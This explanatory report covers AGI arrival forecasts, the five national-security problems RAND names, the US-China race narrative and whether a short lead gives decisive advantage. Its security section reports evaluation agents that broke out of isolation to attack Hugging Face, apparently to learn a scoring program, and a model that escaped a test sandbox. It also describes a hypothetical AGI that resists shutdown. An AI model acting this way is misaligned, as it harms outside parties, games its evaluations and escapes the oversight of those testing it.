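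Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. These staff see new models before anyone else does, but they also chose to work at companies trying to build AGI, so including more of them would probably make the estimated date earlier without necessarily making it more accurate. Nationality may also affect the estimates. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

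### From a conditional median to an even-odds year

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This test needs no outside judge, but it requires respondents to predict other panellists' opinions as well as the technology. The institute had to revise an earlier report after readers pointed out that it had treated forecasts of what other panellists would say as ordinary probabilities, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

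People often quote the experts' median year of 2050 as the date by which AGI is as likely as not, but that year assumes arrival before 2100, to which the experts gave only an 80% chance. To find the unconditional even-odds year, let F(y) be the chance of arrival by year y, assuming arrival before 2100. The unconditional chance is 0.8 × F(y), and it equals 50% when

F(y) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

The year with an unconditional 50% chance is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast. The institute's experts put the 50th percentile at 2050 and the 75th at 2065, and a straight line between those points gives 2057 for the 62.5th. The same method, using the 25th percentile (2039) and the 50th, puts the year with an unconditional 25% chance at about 2042. For superforecasters, the year with an unconditional 50% chance must also be later than their conditional median of 2047.

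These results are approximate because the median of a set of products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%. Their estimates of the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it comes at all, are 90%, 50% and 30%, but we don't know who gave which. Multiplying the medians gives 80% × 50% = 40%. If the 2050 estimates, in the same order of panellists, are 90%, 30% and 50%, the products are about 86%, 24% and 20%, so the true median is 24%. If they are 50%, 90% and 30%, the products are about 48%, 72% and 12%, and the median is 48%. Calculating the exact figure requires both answers from each panellist.

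The medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, most of the forecasts were for much less progress than the heads of AI companies predict.

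### Forecasting platforms and quick polls

Anyone can make a forecast on Metaculus and revise it at any time, so its dates respond quickly to news. But its forecasters are self-selected, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in the question. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a date of October 2032.

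The question behind that date requires a single system to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, score highly on exam questions from dozens of subjects, and solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews. Someone who expects robots to lag could therefore answer 2032 while believing AI will do most desk work by 2029. Metaculus also has an easier question on "weakly general" AI. It needs no robot and combines a simpler conversation test with reading comprehension, school mathematics and an old Atari game. The median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028.

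Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with strong records, kept only an adapted version of the conversation test. To count as AGI, a system has to pass for human when judges compare it with someone in the top 5% who can consult experts. Grace and colleagues give the group's median as 2043, four years later than Metaculus's median at the time. Removing the robot requirement should have made the date earlier, so the difference must have come from the forecasters or from the tougher human opponent.

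When AGI is defined more loosely, some respondents say it already exists. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, describing AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median respondent expected it by about 2031. More than half also thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, which is hard to reconcile with such an early date. With 103 respondents, sampling error alone could move each of these shares by about eight percentage points.

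| Respondents | Asked | Milestone | Even-odds year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 otherwise |
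| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a robotic one | 2032 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 (median expectation) |

### How well such forecasts have done

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI describe a future too vague for anyone to check, and that this vagueness helps sustain investment. The criticism applies less well to a forecast with a date and a stated test, although nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet. The available track record consists of predictions that the same kinds of people made about nearer events.

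Forecasters expected much slower progress in mathematics than AI seems to have made. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 thought AI would take 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of young mathematicians, mentions that an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, was announced in September 2026. If the proof holds up, the 2023 forecast was about 24 years too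 late. The solution would also be early by the estimates of the experts Murphy and colleagues questioned in 2025, who saw only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040.

METR's time horizon also rose faster than the institute's 2026 panel expected. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours, already close to the year-end forecast.

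The experts' longer-range answer is harder to defend. They gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. The experts' shorter-range forecast, a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December 2026, implies a doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours from there takes only 1.2 more doublings, so a date of 2030 implies that each would take about two and a half years. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, but nothing in METR's measurements so far suggests such a sharp slowdown. Even at METR's slow doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would reach eight hours by early 2027, starting from Mythos Preview's result.

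Forecasters have erred or wavered in both directions, so these misses don't show that every forecast is too slow. A forecast that is too late can be proved wrong at any time, while one that is too early is proved wrong only when its date passes, so in a young field the first kind of error shows up sooner. Researchers moved their dates later for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and later surveys. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, which tracks named forecasters, found that only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did.

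A fair test would check whether forecasters are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the events they gave a 10% chance happened. The surprises in mathematics are too few and too selectively remembered to show this. They also concern problems with checkable answers, at which AI has improved fastest. They justify giving the early dates more weight than the panel does, but not subtracting 20 years from 2050. 80,000 Hours adds that publishing papers on a certain type of algorithm does not make someone good at predicting the whole field. That is a reason to prefer practised forecasters, but they were even less accurate about the Olympiad.

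### Turning disagreement into a planning range

Few official sources give a date for AGI. The congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan-style programme for AGI named no year in its recommendation, and the 2030 target in China's 2017 plan is for leadership in AI generally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, looks ahead to 2030 but does not predict when AGI will arrive. It treats a plateau, continued progress at the current rate and dramatic acceleration as all plausible by then. That range is too wide to plan around by itself, but it is a reason to prepare for more than one path.

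A planning office can build its own range, starting by choosing a milestone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's latest update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Averaging that update's date with the panel's would be meaningless, because AI could automate AI research long before it outperforms top professionals in every office job. Both milestones also differ from superintelligence. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

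Next, the office should convert each forecast into an unconditional probability by a date that matters to it, because a median doesn't show the risk of an early arrival. The panel gives about 25% by 2042. Published researchers give 50% on the task wording, and Metaculus's forecasters must give more than 50%, since their median is ten years earlier. An equally weighted average is at least 42%. Giving the panel half of the total weight lowers that minimum to about 38%. Replacing the researchers' task date with their occupation date has a larger effect. In 2023 they gave occupations a 10% chance by 2037, and their dates have since moved earlier, so the equally weighted average would be at least 28%. The office can check whether its decision would change within a range of roughly 25% to 50%, without settling which estimate is correct.

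Whether a given probability of AGI justifies preparation depends on what the preparation costs. If a measure costs C and would avert a loss of B should AGI arrive, it is worth taking when the probability of AGI exceeds C/B. A measure that costs a tenth of the loss it averts therefore needs a probability above 10%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years counts as "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks and would normally trigger mandatory action. AGI's arrival is not itself a catastrophe, so to apply that threshold a planner would first have to multiply the probability of AGI by the chance that its arrival does serious harm. 80,000 Hours argues against waiting for experts to agree, by analogy with passengers who should get off an aeroplane if 30% of experts think it will explode.

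The last quantity is lead time, the number of years a measure takes to work. A measure must begin at least that many years before the probability reaches the chosen threshold. The panel's published figures do not include a year for a 10% chance, but if its unconditional 20% by 2039 builds up evenly from the spring of 2026, it reaches 10% in late 2032. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance at 10% by 2027. An export rule that takes a year to write and enforce could therefore wait until about 2031 on the panel's dates, but is already due on the survey respondents' dates. A secure computing facility that takes five years would have to start in 2027 on the panel's dates. Anything that takes fifteen years, such as a new class of submarine, is already too late on both sets of dates to be ready when the chance reaches 10%. At a 25% threshold, which the panel reaches in about 2042,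 the facility could wait until 2037 and the submarine until 2027.

Governments should also plan for late arrival. The panel's figures imply a 40% chance that AGI comes after 2065 or never, in which case a government that had spent heavily on a crash programme would have gained little from it. AI may still have large effects sooner. The same experts, on average, put a 70% chance on AI mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040. Training officials to evaluate models and protecting AI companies' weights from theft would be useful under nearly every forecast, so an office can begin such work without choosing among the dates. It can divide more expensive projects into stages and decide in advance which results would release funding for the next stage, such as AI agents completing week-long research tasks without help. This works only if the remaining stages can be finished in the time likely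 to be left between those results and the arrival of AGI.

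## What governments fear, and how AGI became a security matter

Officials who agree that AGI may arrive in the 2030s can still disagree about whether to fear a crippling cyberattack, a home-made virus, an AI that ignores its operators, or a war that begins because one side panics. Each fear calls for a different policy, and some of the policies conflict. The dangers may also begin before AGI arrives. At a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), two members of Congress and a range of security experts broadly agreed that the risks grow as AI gains abilities and do not depend on a single milestone.

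### Five problems that call for different policies

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, divided the dangers of AGI into five "hard national security problems". A month later, Mitre (2025) presented them to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

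One fear is that AGI might produce a wonder weapon, a sudden capability that decides a conflict. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike". Cold War strategists used "splendid" for a nuclear attack that destroyed all of an enemy's missiles before it could launch them. The cyber version would exploit so many weaknesses at once that the victim could not strike back through its own networks. This fear is behind most talk of a race, because a lead of a few months could matter if it were long enough to build and use the weapon.

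AGI could also change what makes a state powerful, even if no single weapon causes the change. Mitre calls this a systemic shift, and one of his examples is the contest between hiders and finders. An army that conceals its vehicles under trees relies partly on its enemy having too few analysts to study every image. If AI can study them all, concealment loses much of its value, and so do the forces a country built around it. Mitre draws on Horowitz's history of military innovation to argue that adopting a new technology usually matters more than inventing it first.

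Non-experts might use AGI to build weapons that only specialists can build now. Mitre imagines a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context, though he adds that knowing how to make a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as making one. Software already provides a modest example. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that used its model Claude to search for vulnerabilities automatically. The group found several flaws unknown to the maker of a major security product, and Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They were probably not complete novices, and writing malware requires no laboratory, so the case is weaker evidence about biological weapons.

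Another problem Mitre describes is AI that acts on its own, which he calls an artificial entity. In his example, an AGI with advanced programming skills breaks out of the computers meant to contain it and resists attempts to turn it off. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. These agents were not AGI and showed no sign of a plan to take power, but they attacked a real company that was not part of the test. Chinese models raise the same concern. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox, a sealed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

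The last problem is instability between states. Mitre warns that governments will act on what they believe about a rival's progress, so a false belief could start a conflict as easily as a true one. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the temptation to act early as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. Suppose each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other's AI projects and 2 if both do. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. Sabotage earns each country one more point whatever its rival does, so both choose it and end up with 2 points instead of 3. In the RAND model, wonder weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the problem worse.

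However, the result depends on the payoffs. If retaliation or a wider war lowered the attacker's payoff from sabotage by two points, holding back would be the better choice in every case. Uncertainty about timing makes the calculation harder. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides the race into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government might then panic about a rival that is still years from AGI, or fail to notice that a rival already has it.

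To identify which problem it faces, a government can ask who would do the harm and whether getting to AGI first would prevent it.

| Problem | Source of harm | Would being first help? | A policy aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A rival state | Possibly a great deal | Build the capability, or a defence, before the rival |
| Systemic shifts | A rival that adapts faster | Only with fast adoption | Retrain and re-equip the armed forces |
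| Empowered non-experts | Individuals and small groups | Very little | Restrict dangerous models and materials |
| Artificial entities | The AI itself | No, if haste cuts testing | Test, monitor and contain models |
| Instability | States that misjudge each other | No, and trying may provoke a strike | Communicate and agree limits |

Racing is therefore a direct response to only one of the five problems. It may also aggravate others, since NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) records Mitre telling an audience that progress on one problem can worsen another. Restrictions on models meant to stop attackers can also hinder their victims. Hugging Face said that it analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work.

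### How Washington adopted the race

American security officials worried about Chinese AI before most of them worried about AGI. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI caught their attention. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

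AGI became important to the policy afterwards. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how senior officials came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Axios reported in January 2025 that, in private, Biden's team calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 covered more than the race with China. He directed agencies to adopt AI faster, protect American developers from foreign spies, and have a government institute test new models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Those instructions cover at least three of RAND's problems, and only some of them depend on China.

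A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a much narrower proposal. The first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority for supplies. Its definition of AGI was among the most demanding, requiring AI to be at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

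The Commission's evidence was thin for so large a proposal. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the Commission judged the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. That judgement covers a range of technologies and does not show that China had an AGI programme to race against. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. But exploiting a technology means adopting it, so this history supports training and equipping an army at least as well as it supports a crash programme to invent something.

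The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also less encouraging than the Commission intended, because it shows that a programme justified by a rival's progress can continue after the rival is found to be far behind. The scientists who started the project feared a German bomb. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one, yet the project carried on.

Trump kept the language of a race but changed its meaning. His administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 proposed removing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the Pentagon. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, defined winning as having the world run on American technology rather than China's. Biden's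 officials had mainly feared that China would reach AGI first, which was a reason to deny it chips. If the danger is instead that Chinese technology becomes the world standard, selling American chips to China can look sensible.

Republicans and Democrats in Congress both talk about beating China in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper, quotes a Senate hearing that May at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". The paper argues that such talk has led Congress to sacrifice domestic regulation. Neither quotation specifies what China might win or which danger a victory would remove, so the senators' agreement is limited evidence of what they fear.

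### Cyberattacks make the danger concrete

Until 2026 most of the problems RAND identified were hypothetical. That changed first in cyber security, where a model needs only a computer to do damage and testers can see whether an attack works. In the spring Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. *China's own Mythos is coming*, an opinion article in the Financial Times, called such systems the most capable cyberweapons ever built and concluded that American cyber security depends on maximising the lead over China. Like Anthropic, OpenAI limited access to a cyber model, offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders in a limited preview in May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

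Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* dates Washington's first attempt to govern models of this kind to June 2026, when access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 was restricted. OpenAI released a more capable GPT-5.5-Cyber that month and met far less political resistance than Anthropic had, even though its model rivalled Mythos, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Something besides the models' measured danger seems to have influenced the administration.

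In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", which no earlier model had received. Its 2025 safety framework reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* and related announcements, OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", one level down, only seven months earlier. These are a company's ratings of its own products. A Critical rating invites regulation, which a company would normally avoid, but it also advertises the model's power.

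These models may not have transformed cyber conflict yet, and so far there is clearer evidence of a new capability than of new harm. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* points out that researchers can find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often at lower cost. It also reports that Aisle, a security firm, claims its own system beats Mythos on several tests, though Aisle has a product to sell. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin writes that by mid-September reports of vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but nobody had observed a matching rise in attacks. Defenders may be finding the flaws first, or attackers may be saving what they find.

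On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The choice of an intelligence official rather than a science adviser suggests that the White House now sees AI largely as a security matter. The name is not evidence of a project to build superhuman AI, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

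### What China's security minister fears

Restricting a powerful model to trusted users may reassure the country that chooses them, but probably not its rivals. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not claim that anyone had used either against China. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws rapidly and in bulk and link them into complete attacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. This is a security dilemma in its early stages. Anthropic and OpenAI presented their restrictions as protection for defenders, but Chen saw a capability that Americans had and China might not.

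Chen's article, in a journal published by China's internet regulator, listed six risks. Hacking and the military use of AI overlap with RAND's list. But he put political security first, warning that "hostile forces" could use AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in large quantities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), gave the example of a fake video of Xi Jinping making an announcement he never made. RAND's list has no equivalent category because RAND was writing for a government that does not treat criticism of the ruling party as a threat to national security.

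The remaining risks were espionage and data leaks, the use of algorithms to make decisions in governing society, and foreign technology controls. Chen warned that countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) connects this warning to a July speech in which Xi objected to stretching the concept of national security. Xi's objection has some merit against an export rule that treats every advanced chip as a weapon. But it is awkward coming from Beijing, because Chen himself applies a "holistic approach to national security" to online rumours in his article.

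Chen said little about AI escaping human control, but other Chinese authorities have addressed the risk. In its 2024 safety framework, the internet regulator did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In a new version, published the day after Chen's article, it identified loss of control as a core risk. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control. Both governments can therefore see some of the same dangers, but they may not be willing to discuss them on the same terms. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the *New York Times*, in the report Infobae translated, that Beijing approaches AI safety through rivalry and will not trade political security for an international agreement.

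Chen also called AI "the main arena of global technological competition" (*2026*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). This is good evidence that a senior official believes in a contest over AI, but not of a race to AGI, since he went on to recommend an "application-oriented approach" and, as head of a security ministry, has his own reasons for stressing foreign threats.

### Whether companies sold Washington the race

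In *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim argue that American technology companies promoted the story of a race with China for their own ends. One of them gives many examples in a Transformer article based on the same research. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg faced the Senate over a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned that restricting facial recognition would put America behind China. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration invited comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

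Military suppliers had a more direct interest. Palantir and Scale AI both pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China while winning defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Chinese entrepreneurs can also gain from stressing security threats. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" in June 2026 while promoting his own company's answer to it, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026).

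These examples show that companies used the story and profited from policies it supported, but not that they created the government's belief in it. Defence officials had reacted to China's 2017 plan on their own, and officials and researchers worried about catastrophic risk did much to bring about the 2022 chip controls. The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic says that beating China requires tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, calls them "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Lobbying alone is unlikely to explain American policy, since Washington has spent years restricting the sales of the industry's main chip supplier.

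Critics of Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues usually reply that people who profit from a warning can still be right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published an essay in 2024 warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He might have written the essay to attract investors, but he would probably have made the same investments if he sincerely believed what he wrote.

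The reply is correct that the motive shouldn't count against the claim, but this doesn't make the claim more credible. Suppose a company would tell officials that China is racing with 90% probability if this were true and 80% if it were false, because saying so helps the company either way. An official who starts out 50% confident should be only about 53% confident after hearing it (0.45/0.85). The same caution applies to the critics. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded RAND and another think tank whose alumni helped shape Biden's chip controls. Since its article criticises that circle, the funding is not an obvious reason to doubt it.

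The story of an AGI race can have effects whether or not it is true. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line about a race for dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if the story becomes widely accepted.

Officials can best protect themselves by asking lobbyists for claims specific enough to check. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government funding to keep up. A project on that scale would need buildings, staff and enormous numbers of chips, all of which intelligence agencies know how to look for. One official later concluded that the claim "was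 just being used as a sales pitch".

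## Judging what the first country to AGI would gain

The first country to build AGI might gain control of the world, a profitable export industry, or only a few months with better models than anyone else. The largest of these gains is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma 2026). This is an ability, so a country could have it and never use it.

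### The argument for a decisive lead

The argument has four steps:

1. AGI does AI research, so research speeds up.
2. Faster research soon produces superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence produces new weapons, or an economy that outgrows all others.
4. Rivals can neither catch up nor retaliate in time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that the leader would gain a decisive military advantage in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug in and roughly equal in numbers to the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while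 Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability in that time.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They point out that the doctrine also assumes people can keep a superintelligence under control.

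Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up AI research, including METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but a doubling is far from an intelligence explosion. The prediction that AI will advance to superintelligence rests mainly on opinion. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half the participants in AI Impacts' 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

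Events have partly tested the claim that rivals cannot catch up. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck that predicted the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". By late 2026 no company had such a lead. However, the prediction also covered later models, and AI has not yet automated research.

### What happens to a four-month lead

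Suppose AGI speeds up progress twelvefold, and the leader builds it four months before its rival. In those four months the leader makes 48 months of progress at today's pace. The rival then builds its own AGI and speeds up twelvefold too, so the gap stays at 48 months' worth of progress. But the rival can now cover that distance in four months, so it is still four months behind, as it was at the start.

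Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, once overlooked this distinction. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that at several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 times faster, he reasoned, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it makes progress 100 times faster, about four months should be. He added that a leader that kept its discoveries secret would pull further ahead.

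In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew the last part of the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares the two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind.

The lead in time does change if the two countries accelerate differently:

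| What the rival does | Lead by the calendar | Lead in months of today's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Builds AGI four months later and speeds up twelvefold | 4 months | 48 |
| Builds AGI four months later but has chips for only a sixfold speed-up | 8 months after a year, and growing | 96 after a year, and growing |
| Speeds up sixfold from the start by using the leader's products and published research, then twelvefold with its own AGI | 20 days | 8 |
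| Steals a one-month-old copy of the leader's model and speeds up twelvefold | 1 month | 12 |

Kokotajlo came to think that shared progress strongly erodes any lead. Public discoveries speed up both the leader and the follower, so the gap in time between them shrinks. If most discoveries are public, he thinks, keeping a three-year lead through a period of such rapid progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. Theft closes the gap more abruptly, although the thief needs chips to run what it has stolen. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the key algorithms, and perhaps the weights, unless American laboratories greatly improved their security.

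The Gulf War comparison requires more acceleration than this example assumes. At twelve times today's pace, a four-month lead is worth four years of progress, far less than the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years. Gaining 20 years in four months would require progress to run 60 times faster than today. Aschenbrenner's century of progress in under a decade is only a little over ten times the normal pace, so gaining 20 years would take a lead of about two years. His claim about a lead of years is therefore consistent with his own figures, but his claim about a lead of months requires either much faster progress or a superhuman AI whose abilities do not depend on decades of ordinary engineering.

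### From an invention to a usable weapon

If the leader invents a new weapon four months before its rival and can build and field it within that time, it can use the weapon before the rival has the design. If fielding takes two years, the rival will have the design, and know what it must defend against, 20 months before the leader's weapon is ready. The leader still fields the weapon first if both countries need two years, but a rival that needs only 18 months would field it two months before the leader.

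Armed forces rarely move fast enough to exploit a four-month lead. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief notes that the American military can take more than a year just to certify a vendor and its model. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who stress that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

James Fearon explains why greater intelligence might not remove these delays in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. AGI might design a superb drone swarm, but officials, officers and manufacturers would still have to make thousands of decisions about factories, training and tactics. These people have conflicting interests and private information,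 and there are mathematical limits on how well any procedure can combine their preferences. Aschenbrenner argues that robots will do the building. They may eventually, but existing factories would have to make the first robots, and the rival could use the time that takes.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down older militaries before the leader has deployed anything else widely. Fearon accepts that a country that could clear its own networks of all intruders and disable the enemy's would gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least briefly, but he does not know whether this is realistic. He adds that if both sides can penetrate each other's systems, each will trust its own less and may therefore be more reluctant to attack.

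Even a modest lead could be valuable against a country without nuclear weapons. Fearon's example is Azerbaijan, whose early adoption of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that the technology will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers must expose themselves as they cross ground.

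### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Each can deter an invasion as long as it could still destroy some of the attacker's cities after being hit first, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. Fearon argues that this ability makes North Korea quite safe from invasion, although it has only 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. To dominate a nuclear rival, a country with AGI would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch or stop almost all of them in flight.

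Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let a country disable an enemy's nuclear forces or shoot down its missiles. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected to sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories might also build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

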